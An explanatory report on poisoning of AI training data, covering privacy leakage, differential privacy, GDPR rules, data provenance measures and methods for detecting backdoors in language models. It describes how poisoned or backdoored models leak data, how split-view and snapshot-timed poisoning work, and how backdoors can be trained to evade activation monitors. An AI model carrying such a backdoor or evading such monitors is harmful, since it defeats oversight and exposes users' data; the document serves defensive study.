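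Two features of this experiment favour the attacker. The main tests trained the models to predict the users' questions as well as the answers, which makes a model more likely to memorise the questions. The researchers could also compare the outputs with the real training set, whereas an outsider would have tens of thousands of generated questions and no certain way to tell which ones users had really submitted. This uncertainty matters less to an attacker who only wants a good set of mathematics questions than to one who wants a particular person's secret.

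Model poisoning can also cause leakage. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* describes a supplier who plants a backdoor in a model before publishing it. After a customer fine-tunes the model on private data, the supplier can recover the customer's queries by sending the model a special instruction, using only the ordinary question-and-answer interface. *Be Cautious When Merging Unfamiliar LLMs* (2025) describes a similar risk for developers who combine the weights of several models, because one malicious model can make the merged model reveal personal information. In either case, a check on the customer's own data would find nothing wrong.

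### Differential privacy and its limits

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that no single record changes the result of training very much. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ by one record, and let S be any group of models that training might produce. The guarantee is:

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S)

P is probability, e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon, which no longer stands for the poisoning rate) sets the strength of the protection. When ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so adding or removing one record can make any outcome at most 10.5% more likely. Developers usually achieve this by limiting how far each example can move the weights and adding random noise. Practical versions often allow a small probability that the guarantee fails.

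This limits membership inference because the true-positive rate can be at most e^ε times the false-positive rate. With ε at 0.1, an attacker who wrongly identified 0.05% of non-members as members could correctly identify at most about 0.055% of members, instead of the 50% in the poisoning experiment. Tramèr and colleagues note that the guarantee holds for any dataset, including a poisoned one. It compares two datasets that both contain the poison and differ only in the borrower's record, so adding more poison doesn't weaken her protection. The protection is weaker, however, for a secret that appears in several records.

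Differential privacy also limits how much poisoned data can change a model's behaviour. One poisoned record can make training at most e^ε times more likely to produce a model with a given backdoor. These factors multiply, so the limit for k poisoned records is e^(kε). The table shows this limit when ε is 0.1.

| Poisoned records (k) | Limit on the increase in probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 times |
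| 10 | 2.7 times |
| 50 | 148 times |
| 250 | about 70 billion times |

If training on clean data had a one-in-a-million chance of producing the backdoor, ten poisoned records could raise it to at most 2.7 in a million. For 250 records, the number of documents that was enough for the gibberish backdoor, the formula gives a limit far above 100%, which is useless because no probability can exceed 100%. The noise and the caps might still stop the attack, but this is no longer guaranteed.

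To keep the limit at 2.7 for 250 records, a developer would need an ε of 0.004, which requires much more noise and would normally make the model less accurate. Simpler protections can also reduce accuracy. When Tramèr and colleagues capped each example's influence tightly enough that ordinary membership inference did little better than guessing, the model's accuracy fell from 91% to 87%, and poisoning could still triple the attack's success rate.

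A developer could instead apply the guarantee to each contributor, so that a contractor who supplied 200 bad comparisons would count only once. This would protect better against a dishonest contractor, but not against someone who opened 200 accounts.

### When a model counts as personal data

If a model can reveal people's records, the model itself may fall under privacy law. The Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data protection authorities, whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous and so outside the GDPR. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that such a model is not always anonymous, because personal data can remain "absorbed" in its weights even though they contain no separate records. Authorities have to decide each case on its facts.

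According to the EDPB, a model is anonymous only if both the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model and the likelihood of obtaining such data by querying it, on purpose or by accident, are "insignificant". This must hold for every person concerned, considering all the means that the developer or anybody else is reasonably likely to use. A model built to provide personal data, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, can never be anonymous.

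The relevant means depend on the cost, the time and technology available, and who can reach the model. An authority may accept less testing for a model that only the bank's staff can use than for a public one. But the EDPB also tells authorities to consider direct access to the model and unintended disclosure, which makes theft of the weights relevant. A filter that stops a chatbot from revealing phone numbers makes them harder to get by asking the chatbot, but it may do nothing to stop someone who has the weights.

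The EDPB expects developers to document their precautions, including any use of differential privacy, and to test for attacks such as membership inference, model inversion and the repetition of training data. It warns that passing a test shows resistance only to the attacks tested. Its list of example attacks is open-ended but does not include poisoning. Testing the finished model with the words that precede real secrets has a fair chance of catching the leak that Panda and colleagues created. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes a backdoored base model that reveals a customer's data when given the supplier's special instruction, and the same test would probably miss it.

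If the bank's model is not anonymous, the GDPR applies to the model as well as to the loan files. A bank that gets a non-anonymous model from somebody else should also check whether the developer broke the law in training it, for instance by looking at where the data came from and whether a court or an authority has found an infringement. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR still covers the new loan applications that the bank feeds into it.

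European privacy law therefore already covers most leakage of personal data, whether through extraction, membership inference or successful inversion, and whether or not poisoning made it worse. It does not cover leaked novels, software or trade secrets that contain no personal data, which fall under copyright, contract and trade-secret law.

The GDPR only partly covers model theft. On the EDPB's reasoning, stealing the weights of a model that has absorbed borrowers' records also exposes personal data, so the GDPR's security duties would apply. They would not apply to the theft of an anonymous model, and distillation would raise a privacy question only if the model's answers contained personal data. The GDPR also does not cover every step of a poisoning attack that leads to a leak. The bank may be responsible for the borrowers' data that leaks, but a curator who passed on planted text containing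 no personal data would not be.

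## Tracing, signing and certifying training data

Planted text can pass from a website to a curator, then a developer and finally a bank without anyone checking it. Security agencies have mostly responded by asking for better records of where data came from, who changed it and who vouches for it. These records work well against tampering that happens after a trustworthy party has recorded the data, but much less well against data that was bad from the start. The public summaries that lawmakers now require are too general to help much with either problem.

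### The joint guidance of May 2025

*AI Data Security*, which NSA and its partners published in May 2025, is non-binding advice. The agencies offer it "as is", without warranty, and in the accompanying press release NSA (2025) only encourages organisations to adopt it. They wrote it mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, such as US defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

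Those readers are mostly customers, but only a curator or a model developer can carry out many of the measures, such as recording hashes when a dataset is first published. The advice therefore depends largely on customers refusing to deal with suppliers who ignore it. A defence ministry may have enough buying power to do this, but a bank that downloads a free model has no contract with the developer and very little leverage.

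The main controls are hashes, digital signatures and a provenance ledger. A hash shows that a file has changed but not who changed it, so the agencies also want signatures. The signer keeps one key secret and publishes another that matches it. Software uses the secret key and the file's hash to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed that exact file. NSA wants the original data signed, and every later revision signed by the person who made it. It also encourages organisations to use trusted certificate authorities, which confirm who owns each key.

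The ledger is a signed list of changes that people can only add to. In the usual design, each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so anyone who rewrites an old entry must also rewrite all the later ones. This is meant to prevent any single party from altering the data without leaving a trace. Even a harmless change, such as cropping a photograph for training, should produce a new entry. Before each training run, the developer should verify the database's certificate and, if the check fails, abort the run and audit the whole database. Finding a problem before training wastes much less time than finding it afterwards, since training a large model can take weeks.

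Suppose a contractor changes the bank's repayment records on their way to the training system. If he has no authority to edit them, the signature check fails and the bank finds out before training. If editing them is his job, he signs the change and the check succeeds. The ledger then helps only if somebody later suspects tampering and wants to know who changed the records.

### One photograph and its hash

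Hashes are most useful against split-view poisoning, in which an attacker buys a lapsed domain and replaces the content at web addresses on a published list. Suppose the bank wants a model that values houses from photographs, and uses a curator's list of captioned images. In March 2025, the curator downloads a picture of a terraced house from an estate agent's website, computes its hash, and stores the address, caption and hash in the list. The estate agent later goes out of business and the domain lapses. A stranger buys the domain and puts a different picture at the old address.

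In 2026, the bank's program visits the address, computes the hash of the picture it receives and compares that hash with the one in the list. The hashes don't match, so the program discards the picture. The bank doesn't need to know who bought the domain or what is wrong with the new picture.

NSA says the curator should attach a hash to every item, download the items again from time to time, and remove or flag any that have changed in any way. It says the customer should check every download and discard any that fail.

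An attacker who can edit the list can replace the hash along with the picture, so the curator should sign the list too. Timing also matters, because the hash describes the picture that the curator downloaded, which may not be the one that was there when somebody chose the address. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile. If an attacker had acquired a domain during that year and the curator had computed the hashes at the end, the list would have contained a correct hash of the attacker's picture.

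A hash does not protect against a false edit timed to a Wikipedia snapshot, because the official snapshot already contains the false text. NSA suggests that Wikipedia copy its articles in random order, or freeze edits long enough for reviewers to check them before releasing the snapshot. With either measure, a false edit has to survive longer to get into the snapshot. The agencies admit that reviewers may still miss subtle edits that look valid to people but affect a model.

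### Pages with no earlier copy

A hash cannot reveal that a crawled page was misleading from the start, and visiting the page again may not help either. The NSA repeats Carlini and colleagues' point that there is no realistic limit on how much a page can change between versions. A large change is therefore not a sign of tampering, since it could come from a blogger rewriting a whole post or from someone who stole the blogger's password.

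Common Crawl could sign its archive so that developers would know nobody had altered the stored copies. This would be useful because many developers use the archive, but the signature would not show whether the pages had been poisoned before Common Crawl copied them.

The agencies also recommend content credentials, which are signed records attached to a file that describe who made it and how they edited it. They acknowledge that these records alone cannot show whether the content is true. For example, a propaganda site could sign every article it publishes. If a developer caught one false article, the signature might still help them find the site's other articles, as long as the site kept using the same key.

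NSA concludes that each organisation is responsible for keeping malicious material out of the crawled data it uses, and that an organisation without the resources to check such data should not use it until there is some infrastructure for establishing trust. The bank could follow this advice for the datasets it collects itself, but hardly for the base model, which someone else has already trained on crawled pages. For that model, the bank has to rely on the developer's assurances.

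### What a supplier can certify

The NSA wants developers of base models to certify that their training data "did not contain any known compromised data". It tells customers to strongly consider demanding such a formal certificate from dataset and model suppliers. It asks more of dataset curators, who should certify, to the best of their ability, that a dataset contained no malicious or inaccurate material when they published it. Without that qualifier about ability, no curator of web text could honestly sign the certificate, because the web is full of mistakes.

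The word "known" severely limits the first certificate, because a developer who has never looked for poison can honestly sign it. The agencies do not specify how hard a supplier must look, who would keep a list of compromised data, or whether the supplier must withdraw the certificate if somebody finds poison later. Without these terms, the bank learns almost nothing about the data from the certificate, because the supplier may know little about it.

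The agencies seem aware of this. They call filtering malicious data at web scale "a best-effort endeavor" and consider it impractical to prescribe exact methods. They say suppliers would ideally describe their filters and provide evidence that they work, such as test results.

This would be far more useful than the certificate. If a filter caught 90% of planted documents in a test, a customer could work out that an attacker who planted 2,500 might get 250 through, which was enough for the gibberish backdoor. A customer couldn't do this calculation from a certificate. The figure would apply only to the type of poison used in the test.

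A developer's certificate also depends on those of its suppliers. The scientific preprints in Olmo 3's training data had passed through two other organisations, so a certificate from the developer would depend partly on what those two knew. If one of them gave its data away, it would have little reason to sign anything. Still, having to sign might push a developer to question its suppliers, and the bank would have a written statement to rely on in a dispute.

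The table compares the three kinds of record across several attacks.

| Attack | Hash recorded earlier | Signed ledger | Certificate of no known compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a lapsed domain after the curator recorded the hash | Stops it | Protects the list of hashes | Adds little |
| Editing an article just before a snapshot | No effect | No effect | Helps only if someone noticed the edit |
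| Publishing a new, misleading page | No effect | Shows which site it came from | Helps only if someone has identified the page |
| Submitting bad fine-tuning examples as a contractor | No effect | Shows who submitted them | Helps only if someone has caught the contractor |
| Changing stored files as an intruder | Reveals it, unless the intruder also changes the hash | Reveals it and helps to date it | Adds little |
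| Releasing a base model with a backdoor | Confirms only that the file is the one released | May show which data went in | Worthless if the developer is dishonest |

### Knowing the supplier

Sherman recommends that organisations "Know Your Supplier", drawing partly on practice in finance and export control. A buyer of AI data would check that its vendors and other partners are suitably protected against ordinary security failures, such as theft, and against risks specific to AI, such as poisoning and backdoors. The advice also covers suppliers of model weights and of software for connecting to a model, since they too can let an attacker in.

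These checks can catch invented records, which a hash cannot. Suppose a broker has invented a tenth of the repayment histories it sells. The bank could pick 50 at random and ask the original lenders to confirm them. If the lenders answered accurately, the bank would have about a 99.5% chance of finding at least one invented history. But if a dishonest clerk had planted 50 false histories among 100,000, the same check would have about a 2.5% chance of finding any. Supplier checks are therefore better at exposing large-scale fabrication by a supplier than at finding a small amount of poison in a good supplier's data.

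They also need a supplier to question. Common Crawl's August 2026 archive covers over 33 million domains, too many for anyone to interview every owner. For web data, the bank can only ask whoever collected and filtered the pages what checks they made.

### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials is an inventory of the components in a program. If researchers discover a flaw in one component, organisations can search their inventories to see which of their programs contain it. In May 2026, cyber-security agencies from the G7 countries, in collaboration with the European Commission, published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, which extends the idea to AI (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026).

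The document divides the inventory into seven groups of entries, covering the inventory itself, the overall system, the models, the datasets, the infrastructure, the security measures and the performance indicators. Each dataset has ten entries, including a name, an identifier, a licence, a hash and its provenance. The provenance entry can cover the organisations that contributed data, how they collected it, and the steps for cleaning and labelling it. A model's entries include a hash of its weights and its lineage, meaning the earlier models it derives from. The inventory's author signs it.

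None of this is mandatory. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that following the guidance could help companies meet some of their obligations under the EU AI Act. In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French agency ANSSI notes that the guidance will probably have to adapt to rapid developments in AI.

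In July 2026, the US cyber-security agency and 17 partners issued CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which replaces a 2021 list of minimum elements for software inventories. It covers all software, including AI, and adds ten entries, including a hash for each component and the author's signature. It creates no new legal requirements. It also leaves extra entries for AI outside its scope, so the G7 document remains the more specific guide for AI.

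An AI inventory would be most useful after someone had found poisoned data. If researchers announced that a dataset contained planted documents, the bank could search its inventories for that dataset, and for any base model trained on it, instead of writing to every supplier. This could save a lot of time when many models are derived from the same base model.

The dataset hash is of limited help. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group describes it as a hash of the dataset file. For a collection such as LAION-400M, that file is a list of web addresses, so its hash would still match after an attacker had replaced the pictures at those addresses. The list also needs a hash for each picture. If a developer filters a dataset before training, the hash of the resulting file won't match any that others have published. The bank would then have to rely on the written provenance, where a supplier might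 enter only "web crawl, filtered".

The inventory also has no entry for known problems with datasets, because the entry that links to databases of known vulnerabilities covers only models and systems. The G7 agencies admit that an inventory is not enough without vulnerability scanners and security advisories, but someone would first have to issue such advisories for poisoned data.

Finally, the inventory may be wrong. TechInformed points out that the July 2026 rules do not cover checking that an inventory is accurate and complete. The signature on an inventory proves who wrote it and that nobody has changed it since, but a supplier can sign one that omits a dataset.

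### Public summaries of training data

The EU and California both require developers to publish summaries of their training data. Under the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must post the summaries on their websites. The European Commission issued a template for them in July 2025. California's law, AB 2013, covers generative AI and had taken effect by January 2026. Its high-level summary must include the sources of the data, the rough number of data points, how the developer cleaned the data, and whether it contains personal or copyrighted material.

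*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes documentation, which describes the data, from access, which lets somebody examine it. Access may mean checking whether a particular document is in the data, seeing a sample, or seeing everything. The European and Californian summaries are documentation. The paper compares such rules with the aims of protecting privacy, data quality, copyright, fair testing and data workers, and finds that several of these aims need some form of access. Poisoning is not among these aims, but the paper's scheme applies to it easily.

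A summary would almost certainly not reveal poisoning. A high-level summary of the largest dataset in the gibberish experiment could be the same with or without its 250 poisoned documents, and a random sample would probably include none of them. Once somebody had found a planted page, being able to ask about particular documents would help them learn which models had trained on it. An investigator would need full access to search for poison that nobody had yet reported.

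The early Californian summaries of training data are vague. Shen and colleagues report that OpenAI's summary names only broad categories, such as publicly available data and data from partners, and that Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services. Anthropic's was the most detailed of the three, but none was specific enough to protect copyright or personal data. The summaries would be even less useful for tracing a single web page.

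AB 2013 is vague partly because of lobbying. The first version asked for "a description" of the data. After companies objected that the bill was unclear and threatened their trade secrets, legislators asked only for "a high-level summary" and allowed the number of data points to be given as a general range. They also exempted some systems whose users would have good reason to worry about poisoning, including those used solely for security and those used to operate aircraft in US airspace.

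AB 2013 does not assign an agency to enforce it. California's attorney general can probably bring cases under a general unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A developer that discloses more in its summary gives copyright owners more grounds to sue, so Shen and colleagues think it may be rational not to comply. In the EU, the Commission can fine providers from August 2026.

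Shen and colleagues compare these laws with US food labels, which inspired some of the campaigning for AI transparency. When the Food and Drug Administration tested random products in 1994, it found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet regulators still gave up random testing. Training data lists are harder to check than food labels because nobody can reliably work out from a finished model which sources its developer left out, whereas a laboratory can measure the vitamins in food.

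One advantage of the European template for integrity is that it gives every provider the same format. If summaries named the datasets used, and someone later found that one had been poisoned, customers could quickly compare models to see which had used it. This would do part of what a bill of materials would do, but for the public as well as customers.

### Whether naming sources helps attackers

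A list of sources could also help an attacker decide where to plant poison. None of the experiments so far has compared attacks with and without such a list. The closest evidence comes from the expired-domain study, in which the researchers used published web addresses to identify exactly which domains to buy. An attacker can similarly use Wikipedia's published timetable to work out roughly when to make an edit.

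Disclosing general information about training data probably helps attackers little, because they already know that developers use Common Crawl and Wikipedia. Naming a small forum or the firm that supplies human feedback would be riskier, since an attacker could join the forum or bribe someone at the firm. But an investigator needs the same detail, and a summary too general to help an attacker is unlikely to show whether a particular page was used.

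Secrecy can also make weaknesses harder to find and fix. The researchers could measure the danger from lapsed domains because the lists were public, and several curators added hashes afterwards. Publishing an address with a hash of its content is also much safer than publishing the address alone, because an attacker who finds the domain cannot substitute another picture without failing the check. Developers could reduce the risk further by publishing details only after training, although this would not protect a source they planned to use again.

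Industry's main objection is that disclosure could help competitors. In 2025, xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued to block AB 2013. According to Shen and colleagues, xAI argued that the law violates the US Constitution by forcing companies to reveal trade secrets and by compelling speech, and that it does not make clear how consumers would benefit. The criticism about consumer benefit is partly fair when it comes to poisoning, because the summaries are too vague to help customers. But that vagueness also makes it hard to see what a competitor would learn from them.

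### Reporting to an auditor

Giving the details to a regulator in confidence would avoid much of this conflict. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) proposes this as one of several ways to govern advanced AI through its data. The paper lists 15 mechanisms, although it gives the total as 16 in one passage. Most are meant to stop models from acquiring dangerous abilities, such as designing biological weapons, and six directly concern data integrity.

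Under their reporting proposal, developers above a certain size would disclose their pretraining and fine-tuning datasets to a government auditor through a secure platform, with details of the sources and filters, which is much more than a public summary would contain. The auditor could look up a reported page in every large developer's data, or check whether a supplier's certificate was true. The platform would also be an attractive target for thieves, since it would hold or describe several companies' most valuable data.

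A second proposal would require organisations that scrape the web to record the source of their data in a standard format. A developer who found one planted page could then remove everything else from the same site, including copies that had passed through other datasets. A third would have developers protect training data as carefully as model weights, using access controls, encryption and security audits to make it harder for insiders and intruders to tamper with the data.

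"Proof of training data", the fourth, addresses a weakness in every certificate and inventory, which is that the developer might have trained on other data. Shen and colleagues describe one approach in which the developer commits to a dataset before training, for example by publishing a hash, and later proves that every training step used only that data. The techniques are still at the research stage. They also require exact matches, so changing one comma in an article makes it count as a different document. Even a perfect proof would show only that the developer used the declared data, which could still be poisoned.

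Hausenloy and colleagues also want developers to restrict or monitor who can fine-tune their most capable models, for instance through identity checks. These controls could deter someone from creating a compromised model through a company's online service, but not someone who had already downloaded the weights. They also would not protect the bank's own loan records from a dishonest clerk.

The last of the six is compulsory filtering. Developers would have to use automated filters to remove harmful content before training. Government agencies would set the safety criteria, and auditors would check the results. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that this would remove poisoning attacks as well as dangerous information. Their claim is optimistic, because a filter for bomb-making instructions screens for a known subject, whereas the most effective poison in the agent experiment consisted of plain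 statements that resembled ordinary technical writing.

Two of their other ideas could give attackers new ways to poison data. One is to have volunteers label data as safe or unsafe, but an attacker could volunteer. The other is to place registered markers, called canary tokens, in pages with dangerous content so that developers can find and exclude those pages. An attacker who learned a marker might copy it into accurate pages to get them excluded, and removing good data is also a form of poisoning.

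The proposed order of these measures suits the proposal's aims better than it suits data integrity. Canary tokens come first, followed by reporting and rules that make data vendors verify their customers' identities. Filtering and data security come last, and only if necessary. A regulator worried about poisoning would probably start with data security and reporting, since identifying a dataset's buyer does not show whether anyone has tampered with the data. The auditor would then have the complete data, but would still need a way to recognise poison that nobody had reported.

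## Detecting poison in data and in trained models

An auditor with a developer's complete training data could search it for poison, or examine the finished model for signs that poison had worked. A bank that downloads somebody else's model can usually only examine the model. Some kinds of poison are fairly easy to find in these ways, but no current method can show that a large language model contains none.

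### Searching the data

The simplest check is to read a random sample. Suppose an attacker has planted 250 documents in a dataset of 260 billion tokens. If the documents average 1,000 tokens each, there are 260 million of them. An auditor reads 4,000, a sample size that also appears in Chinese rules on training data. The chance of seeing at least one planted document is:

1 − (1 − 250/260,000,000)^4,000 ≈ 0.0038, or about 0.4%

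To have a 95% chance of coming across a planted document, the auditor would have to read about 3.1 million documents. At a minute each, that would take one person about 26 working years, and the auditor would still have to recognise the planted document.

A sample is much better at revealing widespread problems than rare ones. If all 4,000 sampled documents are sound, the auditor can be 95% confident that less than about 0.075% of the dataset is bad. In a dataset of 260 million documents, that could still leave nearly 195,000 bad ones.

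Automatic filters avoid this problem because they process every document. The NSA recommends using anomaly detection algorithms before training to find items that differ statistically from the rest, and cleaning the data again before every round of training or fine-tuning. A filter might, for example, remove the documents that a small language model predicts least accurately. This would probably catch the gibberish that Souly and colleagues planted, but would be much less likely to catch the plain statements from the agent experiment.

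A filter can be useful here even if nearly everything it flags is clean. Suppose it catches 90% of the 250 planted documents and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. It would flag 225 planted documents and about 2.6 million clean ones, so about one flagged document in 11,600 would be poisoned. An investigator could hardly prove an attack from that, but the developer could discard everything flagged and lose only 1% of its data. The 25 planted documents left would be far fewer than the 100 that failed to produce the gibberish backdoor. The loss may be uneven, though, because a filter for unusual text may also remove text in dialects and small languages.

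### Why performance tests miss backdoors

Ordinary performance tests miss backdoors because their questions don't contain the trigger, and guessing is impractical unless the trigger is very short. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), notes that the vocabularies of modern language models often exceed 32,000 tokens. That allows more than 10²² different five-token triggers.

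In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, to measure how well a defender could find the triggers. On average, the models' scores on four standard tests stayed within roughly 2.5% of those of similar models without a backdoor. Scores on one of the four, a test of truthfulness, changed by up to 10%, falling in models trained to stop refusing harmful requests and rising in models trained to write negatively.

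Hughes and colleagues suggest using such shifts as a warning sign. But they measured the shifts against clean models fine-tuned in the same way, and elsewhere they assume that a real defender has no such model. A bank that saw only one truthfulness score would therefore not know whether it was unusual.

### Reconstructing the trigger

A model tends to memorise the examples that gave it a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that exploits this, much as an attacker exploits memorisation to extract private records. It works in four steps:

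1. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, with no question after it, and collects 510 outputs using different settings for choosing each token. Many of these outputs repeat poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
2. It looks for strings that recur across the outputs.
3. It scores each string by the model's reaction. A string is suspicious if the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, if the output becomes much more predictable, and if the answer differs sharply from the usual one.
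4. It tries the ten most suspicious strings on a set of prompts, and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The researchers tested 47 backdoored models with up to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger made the model repeat a fixed sentence, and the scanner detected 36 (88%). In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five. In one of those five, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Backdoors often respond to approximate versions of their trigger, which makes them easier for the scanner to detect.

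The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21% (at 95% confidence). Even a 1% rate would be a problem for a website that hosts many models. If 100 out of 100,000 models had backdoors, a scanner with an 88% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would find 88 of them and wrongly flag 999 clean models, so only about 8% of the flagged models would have backdoors.

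Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the method requires no knowledge of the planted behaviour. That is true of the search for candidate strings but less true of the last step, where they tested the insecure-code models by measuring how often each candidate led to insecure code. An auditor who reconstructed the trigger for a subtler behaviour might not notice its effect without knowing what to measure.

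The new scanner's developers also tested two rival scanners and found lower detection rates than the rivals' developers had published. The rivals detected 77% and 42% of backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 83% for the new scanner. Although the comparison comes from a competitor, it suggests that a published detection rate may not hold for models that somebody else has poisoned, and this may well be true of the new scanner too.

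Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that its scanner needs the model's files, so it doesn't work on models available only through an online service. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and Microsoft recommends it as one defence among several.

It may also be possible to find a trigger without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, analysed only the weights and identified a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, one with 360 million parameters. In eight models trained to hide the signal, the trigger no longer ranked first overall, but traces of it remained in the weights.

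### Triggers that are not fixed phrases

Hughes and colleagues tried a more direct search. They inserted about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, into about 150 prompts and ranked them by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 test settings, but the researchers had added it to the candidates themselves. An auditor could be sure of including a one-token trigger by testing the whole vocabulary, but could not do this for a longer phrase. Three automated methods that build up an effective string step by step never found the planted trigger.

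Some models also misbehaved in response to almost anything. In one model, 97% of the random candidates caused it to label harmful prompts as safe, so the real trigger's top ranking was uninformative. An auditor who finds a word that gets past a model's refusals may therefore have found a general weakness rather than a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues could separate most real triggers from such words by measuring how strongly each suppressed the model's refusal mechanism, but this requires knowing which behaviour to test for.

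A trigger can also be a subject, with no special word for a defender to find. Some of the ToxScreen models wrote negatively whenever a prompt concerned one particular person, so a defender would have to suspect that person already. It helps the defender that a model can also react to subjects other than the intended one. A model trained to react to various phrases for Joe Biden also reacted to Donald Trump and Barack Obama up to 97% of the time.

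*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether memorisation would reveal a trigger of this kind, an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated outputs was related to the backdoor, which is a weak signal. However, the test doesn't show that the complete Microsoft scanner would fail, because it used one simple sampling setting and the scanner uses 510.

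*You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors whose trigger consists of several short strings scattered through a conversation, and one whose trigger is fine-tuning itself. A bank could download a model with a fine-tuning backdoor, test it, find nothing wrong, and then activate the backdoor by fine-tuning the model on its own loan data. The bank should therefore test the model again after fine-tuning.

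### Monitoring a model in use

If nobody finds the trigger beforehand, an operator may still catch it in use. As a model processes an input, each of its layers computes numbers called activations, and a trigger can make these unusual. *Watch the Weights* (2025) describes a monitor for fine-tuned models that learns the normal range of certain internal measurements from ordinary conversations and flags any input that falls outside that range. It caught 93% to 100% of backdoor uses the first time they occurred, with a false-alarm rate below 1%.

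Whether that rate is acceptable depends on how many inputs the system handles. A bank with 10,000 applications a day would have at most 100 false alarms, which staff could check. A chatbot with 100 million requests a day could have up to a million.

Attackers may adapt to monitors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports near-perfect results for simple classifiers that read a model's activations to detect when it is about to misbehave, but warns that an attacker could train a backdoor to evade a known classifier. Hughes and colleagues tested a related method, training models to keep their activations on ordinary inputs close to those of the original model. Hiding a backdoor this way can weaken it, but does not always stop it from working. Attacks on refusals worked only about 9% of the time, but attacks that made the model write negatively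 still worked about 68% of the time, excluding the largest models, which this training ruined.

Customers who reach a model only through an online service cannot see its weights or activations. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested feeding each of a model's answers back to it as the next prompt. Across six backdoored models, a trigger surfaced in 2.16% of rounds, compared with 0.83% when the researchers repeated the same prompt. Neither method found anything in one of the six models. Clean models produced two false alarms in 1,185 rounds. Both came from the unmodified Llama-3.2, so an auditor who acted on a single alarm would have wrongly concluded that it was backdoored.

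### Voting among separately trained models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits the effect of poison without having to find it, unlike the methods described so far. It divides the training data into separate slices, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on every answer. A hash of each example determines its slice, so adding an example changes only one slice and therefore at most one vote.

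Suppose 700 models vote for one answer and 200 for another. Each poisoned example can at worst move one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. After 249 such examples, the vote is 451 to 449 and the answer stands. After 250, it is a tie. In general, if the winner has V₁ votes and the runner-up V₂, the answer is safe against k added or deleted examples as long as:

V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1

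Altering an existing example counts as deleting one and adding another, so the same vote survives only 124 alterations. The guarantee holds regardless of the attacker's skill or the type of poison. But it applies to one answer at a time, and an answer with a closer vote has less protection.

This method lowers accuracy because each model learns from much less data. The last column below shows how many training images could be added or deleted without changing the vote for at least half of the test images.

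| Images | Slices | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| Everyday objects | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Everyday objects | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

Digits are easy enough that a model can learn them from a very small slice of the data. For traffic signs and everyday objects, using more slices weakened the protection, because the models became too inaccurate to agree. A vote can withstand at most half as many changes as there are models, so protection against 250 poisoned examples would take at least 500 models.

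The method could suit a bank that only needs a yes or no on each loan. If the bank split 100,000 past loans into 200 slices, each model would learn from about 500 of them. If 160 models predicted that an applicant would repay and 40 that she would default, a dishonest clerk could not have changed the outcome by adding 50 false histories.

Splitting the training data among many models and having them vote is much harder to apply to large language models. If a developer divided 260 billion tokens among 900 models, each would get about 289 million, while even the smallest model in the 250-document experiment trained on 12 billion. The developer would also have to run all 900 models to choose each token of an answer. The guarantee for each token also holds only if poison has not changed any earlier token.

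Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, point out that a harmless change of wording shouldn't count as a successful attack, so they also calculate how many poisoned examples it would take to produce a specific harmful output. For an agent's calls to software tools, they could give guarantees against changes to up to 0.5% of the dataset. In practical backdoor tests, voting cut the attack's success rate from 40–48% to below 6%.

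These guarantees cover the data used after pretraining. If every model in the vote starts from the same compromised base model, they may all be wrong together. Ghitu and Wicker also acknowledge that running the models takes a lot of computation, and that fine-tuning only part of each model reduces the computation but weakens the guarantees. A much better general method may not exist. If a conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is correct, partition aggregation comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection when the models learn as efficiently as possible from their data.

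The NSA recommends combining several distinct models in an ensemble, because poison may affect only some of them. This works only if the poison doesn't reach most of the models, and ten different models trained on the same web crawl could all learn the same backdoor.

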